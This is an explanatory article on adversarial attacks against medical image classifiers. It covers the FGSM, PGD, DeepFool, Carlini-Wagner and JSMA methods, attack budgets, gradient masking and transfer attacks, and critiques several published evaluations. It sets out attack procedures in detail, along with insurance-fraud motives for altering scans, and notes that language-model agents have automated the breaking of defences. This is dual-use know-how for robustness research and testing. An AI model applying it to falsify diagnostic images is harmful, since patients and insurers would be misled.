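# Pruning, attention modules and the adversarial robustness of medical image classifiers

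## Medical image classifiers and the attacks used to test them

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a picture, such as a chest X-ray, a photograph of the retina or a close-up of a mole, and outputs a diagnosis or a grade of disease. Almost all are now neural networks, which learn their task from labelled examples. Some need no specialist to interpret their results, such as IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in April 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs.

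These networks share a weakness with other image classifiers. An attacker can make them output a wrong diagnosis by changing many pixels very slightly, in a pattern computed from the network's own weights, so that the picture looks the same to a human eye. Such a picture is called an adversarial example. Some of the many proposed defences alter the network itself. Pruning removes weights after training, and attention modules add small sub-networks that rescale the network's internal features. *Enhancing adversarial defense for medical image analysis systems with pruning and attention* (Chen, Zhao and Chen, 2021) combined both changes in one network and tested it on X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images. It is hard to tell whether either change helps, because a weak attack can make a network look robust. The answer largely depends on how the attacks work and what their success rates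 count.

### From pixels to class scores

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers. Chen and colleagues cropped their images to 224 by 224 pixels, and with three colour channels each image contains 150,528 numbers. A convolutional network processes these numbers in layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights, often three by three. The network slides each filter over the image, multiplies the values under it by the filter's weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch of image resembles the filter's pattern. In most designs, the network then sets negative sums to zero before passing the resulting maps to the next layer. Early filters respond to edges and spots, which later filters combine to detect textures and shapes.

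The final layer computes one weighted sum of the last features for each class. These sums are the class scores, or logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of class i, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. When one image can show several diseases, as a chest X-ray can, developers usually replace softmax with a separate probability that each disease is present.

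Training sets the network's weights by reducing a loss function, which measures how wrong the network is on an image whose correct label is y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the correct class. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is 0.11; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

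The same calculation also gives a slope for every pixel while the weights stay fixed, and most attacks start from these slopes. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) explain in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* that training uses gradients to update the network's parameters, while an attacker uses them to update the input.

Medical image classifiers rarely start from random weights, because hospitals have far fewer labelled images than the internet does and a modern network has millions of weights to set. The ResNet-34 used by Chen and colleagues has about 21 million weights, and one of their three datasets has only about 10,000 images. Developers therefore take a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million everyday photographs in 1,000 categories, replace its last layer with one for the medical classes, and continue training. This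 helps because filters for edges and textures are useful for both kinds of image. The most common starting point is a ResNet (residual network), in which shortcut connections add the input of each block of layers to its output. These connections keep the gradient from shrinking as it passes back through many layers, which makes networks of 34 or 50 layers practical to train.

### The image collections

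Studies in this field often use the same few public datasets. The chest X-ray dataset from the US National Institutes of Health, often called ChestX-ray14, has 112,120 frontal images from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 diseases and one for "no findings". The diabetic retinopathy dataset comes from a competition on the website Kaggle. Its retinal photographs are from EyePACS, a screening platform, and a clinician graded each from 0 (no disease) to 4 (proliferative disease, the most advanced stage). HAM10000 has 10,015 dermatoscope images of pigmented skin lesions in seven categories, including melanoma.

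Newer work often uses MedMNIST+, a bundle of 12 smaller datasets from nine kinds of imaging, with all images at 224 by 224 pixels. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) lists its training sets, which range from 546 breast ultrasound images to 165,466 microscope images of tissue. One of the largest holds 97,477 optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, cross-sections of the retina made with light, in four classes. The bundle's chest and skin sets are repackaged from the NIH X-rays and HAM10000, so two papers can use the same images under different names. Di Salvo and colleagues compared five architectures, all starting from ImageNet weights. They scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy over the classes, because some classes vastly outnumber others and a network can do well on plain accuracy by favouring the common ones.

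### Who might alter a medical image

Money is the most commonly cited motive for attacking these systems. American insurers often require a particular test as proof of diagnosis before they pay a claim, and *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) compares an attack on such a system with upcoding, the existing practice of looking for combinations of billing codes that raise the payment. The same paper points to drug trials, where an algorithm's reading of images might one day determine whether a product worth billions succeeds. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) adds false referrals and needless prescriptions, and notes that imaging systems had the most security problems of any connected medical devices. None of this shows that such fraud happens. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense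 for Medical Image Analysis*, concede that it is difficult to imagine how anyone would carry out the attacks on a real diagnosis system, and Chen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that doctors still made most diagnoses and that the harm was not yet obvious. Researchers can also use the attacks to measure how small a change to an image can turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one.

### What counts as a small change

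Dong and colleagues give the standard definition of an adversarial example. Adding a perturbation δ to an image x with correct label y produces an adversarial example if the network assigns x + δ a label other than y and the distance between x and x + δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. All but one of the attacks below assume the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture and every weight.

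Distance needs a definition of its own, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three in common use:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ, however much each one differs.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.

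The three norms can disagree about which of two changes to an image is larger. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, adding 0.01 to every value of a 224 by 224 colour image gives an L∞ distance of 0.01, an L2 distance of about 3.9 and an L0 distance of 50,176, the total number of pixels. Turning a single white pixel black gives an L∞ distance of 1, an L2 distance of about 1.7 and an L0 distance of 1. The second change is smaller by L2 and L0 but a hundred times larger by L∞. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which norm is best, since none of them matches human perception perfectly. Studies of medical images mostly use L∞.

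Differences in pixel scale make attack budgets harder to compare across papers. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Many researchers divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1, but others do not. Chen and colleagues normalise pixels to the 0-to-1 range and give one of their attacks a budget of 0.01, which is about two and a half grey levels. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites budgets from 2 to 32, which make sense only on the larger scale and correspond to about 0.008 to 0.125 on the smaller one.

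An attack budget means little without its norm and scale, but some papers omit them. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) normalises its X-rays with the mean and standard deviation of ImageNet photographs, which stretches the range of pixel values to more than four units. In the field's best-known example, a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon, the budget ε is 0.007. That is one grey level in the units of that network, but one grey level on the 0-to-1 scale is 0.004.

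### Attacks within a fixed budget

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it with a single formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attacker uses a single gradient calculation to find the slope of the loss L for every pixel, keeps only the sign of each slope, and moves each pixel by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss.

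Goodfellow and colleagues based FGSM on an argument about linear functions. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average size m. Moving every pixel value by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by ε·m·n. This shift grows with the number of pixel values, while the L∞ distance stays at ε. With 150,528 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the score moves by about 15. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make them close to linear because this eases training. They also tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised that rate to 99%.

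FGSM perturbs an image in a single step, and on a curved loss surface a long step can overshoot or go in the wrong direction. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports a sign of this on ImageNet, where the error rate under FGSM stays between 63% and 69% while the perturbation budget grows sixteenfold.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

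xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The attack runs as follows.

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every pixel by a small step α.
3. Apply the projection Π: if any pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid range, pull it back to the limit.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps, and perhaps start again from other random points.

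Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points with nearly the same loss, and they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. That conjecture has held up only in part. PGD is still the default, but its result depends on the step size and loss function that the tester chooses. Chen and colleagues list a PGD step size of 0.05 but no budget, so the strength of their attack is unclear.

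### Attacks that search for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD try to change the classifier's prediction with a perturbation of fixed maximum size. Other attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with a classifier that has two classes and a single score f, positive for one class and negative for the other. The decision boundary is the set of images where f is zero. If f is linear with weights w, the boundary is a flat surface, and the shortest path to it has an exact formula:

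r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

The length of this step is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. For a neural network, DeepFool treats the score as linear around the current image and uses the score's gradient in place of w. It takes the step and repeats the process from the new point until the label changes. With more than two classes, it computes the distance to the boundary of every other class and steps toward the nearest. The steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, so the algorithm finally lengthens the whole perturbation by a small overshoot, 2% in the original paper. For the L∞ norm, the step becomes −f(x) · sign(w) / ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

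DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation that fools a network, but it comes much closer than FGSM. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested both attacks on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network. DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM at the smallest budget that fooled the network on 90% of images.

Carlini and Wagner turned the search into an optimisation with two competing terms:

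minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

The first term keeps the change small. The second, g, is the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the score of the class the attacker wants, and it drops to zero once the attacker's class wins. An optional setting κ makes the attack continue until that class wins by a margin. The constant c sets the weight of g relative to the first term. If c is too small, the image barely changes and the label stays the same, but if it is too large, the optimiser overshoots the decision boundary and changes the image more than necessary. The attack therefore runs a binary search for the smallest c that works. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, it writes each one as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and optimises v. At the end it rounds to whole grey levels so that the result can be saved as an image.

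This process is slow. Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each of 20 values of c, though they found that 1,000 steps nearly always came close to the same result. Chen and colleagues allowed at most 10 iterations.

Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. It had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the extra effort of the new attack let it succeed on every image. This showed that adversarial examples still existed for the distilled network and that the earlier attacks had failed to find them.

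The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from Papernot and colleagues, is designed to change few pixels. It computes how every class score responds to every pixel, then ranks the pixels by how much changing them would raise the score of the attacker's target class and lower the others. It changes the top-ranked pixels and repeats the process until the label flips or it reaches its limit on changed pixels. On handwritten digits, it succeeded 97% of the time while altering about 4% of the input, or about 32 of 784 pixels. JSMA can change each of these pixels a lot, so a defence against faint, widespread noise may not work against it.

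### A classifier with two weights

A two-pixel image shows how the attacks relate. Its pixels have values 0.6 and 0.2, and a linear classifier with weights (3, −4) gives it a score of 3 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.2 = 1. A positive score means "disease", which is correct here, and a negative score means "healthy".

The L2 norm of the weights is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the L2 distance to the boundary is 1/5, or 0.2. The weights' absolute values add up to 7, so the L∞ distance to the boundary is 1/7, or about 0.143.

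FGSM raises the loss by lowering the score. It subtracts ε from the first pixel and adds ε to the second, which lowers the score by 7ε. At ε = 0.1 the score is 0.3 and the diagnosis is unchanged, but at ε = 0.15 the score is −0.05 and the diagnosis flips. PGD with a step size of 0.05 reaches the same result in three steps, after intermediate scores of 0.65 and 0.30, because the gradient of a linear score has the same signs everywhere. PGD has an advantage over FGSM only when the score is nonlinear.

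DeepFool's step is −1 × (3, −4) / 25 = (−0.12, 0.16). It has length 0.2 and lands exactly on the boundary. The 2% overshoot then carries it across.

| Change to the image | New pixel values | New score | L2 size | L∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600, 0.200 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 0.500, 0.300 | 0.30 | 0.141 | 0.100 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.15 | 0.450, 0.350 | −0.05 | 0.212 | 0.150 |
| DeepFool step (L2) | 0.480, 0.360 | 0.00 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
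| The same with 2% overshoot | 0.478, 0.363 | −0.02 | 0.204 | 0.163 |
| DeepFool step (L∞) | 0.457, 0.343 | 0.00 | 0.202 | 0.143 |

An attack that is optimal in one norm can make a larger change than necessary in another. DeepFool's step is the shortest possible in L2, but it changes one pixel by 0.16 and would exceed an L∞ budget of 0.15, which FGSM stays within.

The Carlini-Wagner attack finds the same point by a different method. In this example it minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c × (the score, while it is positive), and the solution is δ = −(c/2) × (3, −4) for any c up to 0.08. At c = 0.04 the attack stops halfway to the boundary, with a score of 0.5. At c = 0.08, the smallest value that reaches the boundary, δ is (−0.12, 0.16), which is DeepFool's step.

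Chen and colleagues report a DeepFool overshoot of 9, whereas the original paper used 0.02. If their software applies the overshoot as the original algorithm does, it multiplies the perturbation by ten. In the two-pixel example, the perturbation's length would grow from 0.2 to 2.0, which is longer than the diagonal of the space of two-pixel images. A test at that setting would no longer measure the smallest change that fools the network.

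### Robust accuracy, distance and success rate

Three measures summarise the outcome of an attack on a set of test images. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each image by up to ε. Minimal distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify a given image, and it is zero if the network already misclassifies that image. Papers usually report its mean or median across images. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack works, but its exact definition varies between papers.

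Robust accuracy at a budget of ε is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and whose minimal distance is greater than ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its formal definition. No permitted change can fool the network on these images. If an image's minimal distance is ε or less, the smallest fooling perturbation is within the budget, and a perfect attacker would find it. The two-pixel image counts toward robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.14 but not at 0.15.

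Both families of attack can overestimate a network's robustness. PGD can miss a perturbation that exists, and DeepFool can find one that is larger than necessary, so that the distance it reports exceeds the true one. Either error makes robust accuracy come out too high. Every figure from an attack is therefore an upper bound on the network's robustness, and a stronger attack can only lower it. If two well-run attacks from different families disagree in the same norm, the lower figure is the better estimate.

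Converting between minimal-perturbation and fixed-budget attacks is routine. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), a single run of a minimal-perturbation attack gives robust accuracy at every threshold ε, because one only has to count the distances above ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testers, suggests a binary search over ε for each image to measure distance with a fixed-budget attack. Pintor (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, introduced an attack that adjusts ε as it runs, maximising the error within the current budget and moving the budget toward the boundary.

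AutoAttack, the usual benchmark since 2020, draws on both families. Croce and Hein (2020) assembled it from four attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One of these uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that does not depend on the overall scale of the class scores. The third is a minimal-perturbation attack, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four attacks.

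The choice of loss mattered more than the step rule. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of cross-entropy is close to zero, so PGD has almost no gradient to follow. This is one form of gradient masking. Across the models trained for L∞ robustness, average robust accuracy under the self-adjusting PGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy and 48.5% with the scale-free loss. Croce and Hein ran the full set of attacks on more than 50 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models.

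Attacks are still hard to run well. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored 102 attack implementations by how close each came to the best combined result of them all. On the same set of small photographs, the self-adjusting PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, so a tester using the second library would have reported far higher robustness.

The choice of ε also affects how defences rank. Scionis and colleagues plotted robust accuracy against ε for published defences and found that the curves cross. When they moved away from the usual L2 budget, 17 defences for small photographs changed rank by five places or more. Like the 2019 guidelines, they recommend comparing whole curves.

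Success rates need the most care because papers calculate them differently. Imagine 100 test images, of which the network classifies 90 correctly before an attack and 45 afterwards. Robust accuracy is 45%. Under Cinà and colleagues' formula, which counts every image the network gets wrong, the success rate is 55%. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides by the images that were correct at the start, which gives 45 out of 90, or 50%. Xu and colleagues report a fooling ratio, the share of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. Here it could be anywhere from 45% to 55%. For DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, a success rate with no distance limit is close to meaningless, since an attack that can alter an image by any amount should always succeed. Under the 2019 guidelines, testers should report the distance or state a cut-off. Chen and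 colleagues kept only the altered images that had fooled an ordinary ResNet-34, so the success rate against that network is 100% by construction, and then tested those images on the pruned and attention-equipped versions.

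## Attacks on the defended network and attacks carried over from another

Chen and colleagues tested a transfer attack, using images computed on an ordinary ResNet-34. The attacker computes images on one network, the surrogate, to fool another, the target. In a white-box attack, the surrogate and the target are the same network, so the attacker works from the target's own weights. A network that resists most transferred images can still misclassify every image in a white-box attack.

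### What the attacker knows

Security researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, who also knows the details of any defence. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* applies the rule to classifiers. A network that is robust to white-box attackers is also robust to attackers who know less, but the reverse does not follow. A successful white-box attack proves that the network is vulnerable at that budget, but an attack can fail either because the network is robust or because the attack is poor.

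A transfer attacker has no access to the target network and instead makes adversarial images using a surrogate, relying on separately trained networks tending to make the same mistakes. A successful transfer attack also proves that the target is vulnerable, but a failed one shows only that images made with this surrogate, attack and perturbation budget do not fool the target.

In a query-based attack, the attacker submits images to the target and sees its output. If the output includes probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by repeatedly making small changes to the image and recording how the probabilities change. Some methods need only the label. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the target already misclassifies and moves it closer to the original, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. Its perturbations are often about as small as those of the best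 white-box attacks, but query-based attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. A failed attack therefore shows only that the network resisted it for the number of queries the tester allowed.

An adaptive attacker has white-box access and redesigns the attack around the defence. The redesign matters because researchers tuned the standard attacks on other networks, and the default settings may work badly on a new one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* describes tests without adaptive attacks as "of very limited utility". Withstanding a serious adaptive attack is the best evidence of a network's robustness short of a mathematical proof.

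Even adaptive tests by a defence's own designers have a poor record. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used only known techniques to break thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been adaptively tested by their designers. One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, deliberately disrupts gradients. Designers had often reused an attack that someone else had built for an earlier defence.

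Agents built on language models have begun to automate adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues had concluded nobody could do. In *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025), one such agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as homework exercises and 9 of 51 in researchers' own code. Such agents have become much more capable since.

### Gradient masking

When a white-box attack fails on a vulnerable network, the most common cause is gradient masking. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) describes a masked network as one whose decision boundary is as close to the image as before, but whose gradient no longer points toward it, whereas a robust network's boundary lies farther from the image.

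Defensive distillation, which the Carlini-Wagner attack defeated, shows how this can happen. It divides the class scores by a constant, typically 100, during training but not afterwards, so the finished network's scores are about 100 times larger than usual. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of the scores for each image and found an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Scores that large push the predicted probability of one class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. For some attacks, dividing the scores by 100 again restores the gradient.

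Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for the same defect in nine defences that one conference, ICLR 2018, had accepted. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers found a way around each cause:

- Some defences included a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. The attackers ran that step normally but replaced it with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient.
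- Others changed the image or the network at random for each prediction. The attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws.
- A third group ran the image through so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. The attackers rewrote the problem in terms of other variables.

These methods broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially. Without any added adversarial training, the six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the seventh kept 55%. The two defences without masked gradients both used adversarial training. The stronger kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at an L∞ budget of 0.031.

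Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a white-box attack is not working properly. The attack is suspect if one-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones, if attacks without gradients succeed more often than white-box attacks, or if random noise finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. It is also suspect if allowing larger changes to the image does not raise the success rate, or if an attack with no limit on those changes still fails on some images. An attack with no limit should always succeed, because it can turn any image plain grey.

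A different pattern appears when a network remains accurate under FGSM but not under PGD, the stronger attack. Gomes proposed a large gap in accuracy between the two attacks as a further sign of masking and measured it on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with all attacks at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
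| Trained on FGSM examples (a failed run) | 78.0 | 73.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on PGD examples | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 |
| Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 39.0 |

The second network had learned to defeat FGSM without becoming robust. In networks like it, the loss rises steeply close to the image and then falls again, so a single long step lands beyond the peak. Another network, trained on FGSM examples with twice the budget, correctly classified 71% of clean images and 88.5% of images after an FGSM attack at that budget, but PGD reduced its accuracy to zero.

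The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is only a rough guide to whether a network's gradients are misleading. The undefended network also fell from 43% under FGSM to 0% under PGD, because a single step makes a weak attack. Adversarial Interpolation had almost no gap, yet AutoAttack cut its accuracy to 39%, so its gradients were misleading for PGD as well. The cause of a collapse under PGD hardly matters for judging robustness, because a network with 0% accuracy under PGD has no robustness at that budget, whatever its accuracy under FGSM.

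### Why the smallest perturbations transfer badly

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack stop soon after the image crosses the surrogate's decision boundary. A second network has a slightly different boundary, so it may still classify the image correctly.

The two-pixel image from the previous section has pixel values of 0.6 and 0.2. DeepFool with a 2% overshoot moved them to 0.478 and 0.363, just far enough to fool the first classifier. Suppose a second classifier ignores the second pixel and computes its score as 5 times the first pixel minus 2.3. It scores the original image 0.7 and the DeepFool image about 0.09. Both scores are positive, so it still outputs the correct diagnosis, "disease", for the DeepFool image.

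This second classifier is nonetheless easier to fool. Its boundary is 0.7/5 = 0.14 from the original image, compared with 0.2 for the first classifier, so a white-box attacker only has to darken the first pixel by slightly more than 0.14. A tester who tried only the transferred image would wrongly rank the second classifier as more robust.

A slightly larger change to the image fools both networks. If DeepFool overshoots by 17% instead of 2%, the image crosses both decision boundaries. FGSM at ε = 0.15 also fools both networks, because it applies the full ε instead of stopping at the first boundary.

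Real networks behave similarly. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured the distance between the boundaries of different models, using handwritten digits and Android apps. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were closer to each other than to the test example. A perturbation therefore needed to be only slightly larger than the minimum that fooled the surrogate to transfer. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) notes that attacks that look for the smallest change transfer less well, and attributes this partly to the difference between boundaries.

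Without a confidence margin, an attack may fail to transfer only because the target was trained separately from the surrogate. Testers can correct for this by using examples that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence, as Carlini and Wagner did in their own transfer tests with their attack's margin setting, κ.

### An 8-bit network for malaria microscopy

Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) ran both kinds of test on the same network in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a study of classifiers that detect malaria parasites in images of single blood cells. Such classifiers would run on phones or cheap microscopes, so their developers want them small. Quantisation shrinks a network by storing its weights as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit decimals. Unlike pruning, it keeps every weight and only makes it less precise. The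 study therefore provides no evidence about pruning, but it does show how a compressed network can appear robust.

The main network was Swin-Tiny, a transformer with 29 million parameters. A transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence the others, and Swin-Tiny does this within small windows. Hasan and colleagues started from ImageNet weights and used 27,558 cell images, half of which showed parasites. Quantisation cut the network from 110 to 28 megabytes, and accuracy stayed at about 98%.

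They had expected the rounding to integers to act as a shield, and at first it seemed to.

| Attack | L∞ budget | 8-bit Swin-Tiny | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | not stated; the tests went up to 0.1 | 68% | 15% for full-precision Swin-Tiny |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.03 | 0% | 0% for MobileNetV3 |
| Transfer from MobileNetV3 | 0.1 | 81% | 82% for full-precision Swin-Tiny |

MobileNetV3 is a small convolutional network. The 8-bit network failed completely under PGD at a perturbation budget of 0.03, less than a third of the 0.1 at which it resisted the transfer attack. The pixel scale seems to run from 0 to 1, which would make these budgets about 8 and 25 grey levels. Accuracy under PGD was 0%, far worse than guessing, because the network classified every infected cell as healthy and every healthy cell as infected.

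Hasan and colleagues attribute the FGSM result to gradient masking. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so a single gradient calculation through it would not show the attacker how to change the image. Their published procedure does not fit this explanation, because it computes the gradients for both FGSM and PGD on the full-precision network and then tests the resulting images on both that network and its 8-bit copy. If the experiments followed this procedure, no gradient ever passed through the rounding, and the 68% is a transfer result. A single step that fooled the full-precision network on 85% of images often failed to fool the 8-bit copy.

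The 0% under PGD holds under either reading. If the images were generated using the full-precision version, the defense is even weaker, since an attacker would not need the 8-bit weights.

Quantisation doesn't explain the transfer result either, because the full-precision network did just as well. Hasan and colleagues attribute the result to the difference between a transformer and a convolutional surrogate. That is plausible, but they used only one surrogate, and their description of the attack is inconsistent. In the text, the attack follows only MobileNetV3's gradients, but the written procedure starts from images that PGD has already altered.

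A third network, the transformer ViT-Tiny, showed no benefit from quantisation even under FGSM. Both its versions fell to about 61% at ε = 0.1, and PGD reduced it to 0% as well. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2026) report in *TRIQDEF* that quantisation weakens attacks that make small changes to individual pixels, but that conspicuous patches confined to one part of the image still transfer between networks of different precision.

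### What makes attacks transfer between medical networks

The most detailed study of this question is *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, from 2020. It trained two convolutional architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, separately on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes. Some networks started from ImageNet weights and others from random weights. The attacks were FGSM and PGD with a budget of 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about two and a half grey levels.

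The study measured AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 0 means the network ranks every healthy image above every diseased one. The table shows averages over the two attacks and the two architectures.

| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, ImageNet start | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
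| No attack, random start | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, both ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same architecture, both random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Different architectures, both ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different architectures, both random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Attacks on the retinal and X-ray networks were much more effective when the attacker's network and the target were both pretrained on ImageNet, even if their architectures differed. When only the target was pretrained, the attack on retinal images largely failed, and AUC stayed at 0.80 with the same architecture. The effect of shared pretraining was strongest where pretraining had improved accuracy most, and it reversed on lymph node images, where pretraining brought no improvement. This is probably because networks that keep more of what they learned from ImageNet have more similar decision boundaries.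 The result is a concern for medical imaging because most developers start from the same public weights.

Transferred attacks were weaker in nearly every comparison where the surrogate and target had different architectures. Different training data also weakened them. When the surrogate was trained on a separate half of the retinal photographs, the target's AUC under attack rose from 0.44 to 0.56, and when that training set was halved, it rose to 0.75. Earlier studies of medical networks assumed that the attacker has exactly the target's training images, which makes transfer look easier than it would be for an attacker without them.

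With a tenth of the training images, transferred attacks barely affected the randomly initialised retinal network, lowering its AUC from 0.61 to 0.60. This small drop is not good evidence that random starting weights protect networks trained on small datasets, because the network was already little better than guessing. The pretrained version's AUC fell from 0.88 on clean images to 0.13 under attack from a surrogate of the same architecture.

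FGSM can also beat PGD in a transfer test when the target network doesn't mask gradients. On retinal images, with the same perturbation budget, FGSM cut AUC to 0.44 and PGD cut it to 0.56. PGD fits its perturbation more closely to the surrogate, and some of that fit probably doesn't transfer to another network. The warning signs for gradient masking therefore apply only to white-box attacks.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) is larger and newer but harder to use. The study ran seven attacks on seven networks and four medical datasets at five budgets, and recorded the success rate, the L2 size of each perturbation and two measures of how much it degraded the image. Success hardly depended on the perturbation's size or on either measure of degradation. As the budget grew sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, the success rate of transfer attacks between convolutional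 networks rose only from 75.5% to 79.0%. Between transformers, it stayed above 91% at every budget.

These rates are probably a poor measure of how well the attacks work. Curl and colleagues took networks with ImageNet weights, did not train them on the medical images, and counted every misclassified image as a success. A network that guesses at random among seven skin diagnoses would have a "success rate" of about 86% before any attack. That would explain why the budget made so little difference. Their most effective transfer attack, at 92.3%, combined the gradients of all the networks in a family, apparently including the target's own, so it was not really a transfer attack. Their advice to report perturbation size and image quality alongside success is still sound, but the success rate should cover only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

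### The case for transfer tests

Many real attackers would not have access to the model. A clinic that wants an insurer to pay for a procedure can alter the scan it submits but is unlikely to have the weights of the insurer's software. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* treats attacks without full access to the target as the most realistic case and finds them harder than white-box results suggest. Perturbations became visible before the attacks reached their full effect. The paper recommends that developers supplement explicit defences by using private training data and unusual architectures and publishing less about their designs, provided accuracy does not suffer much.

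*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* accepts reliance on a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A network's weights are hard to replace because the defender must train and validate a new network. Resistance to transferred attacks is still useful against an outsider, but the defender can lose that protection if someone steals the weights.

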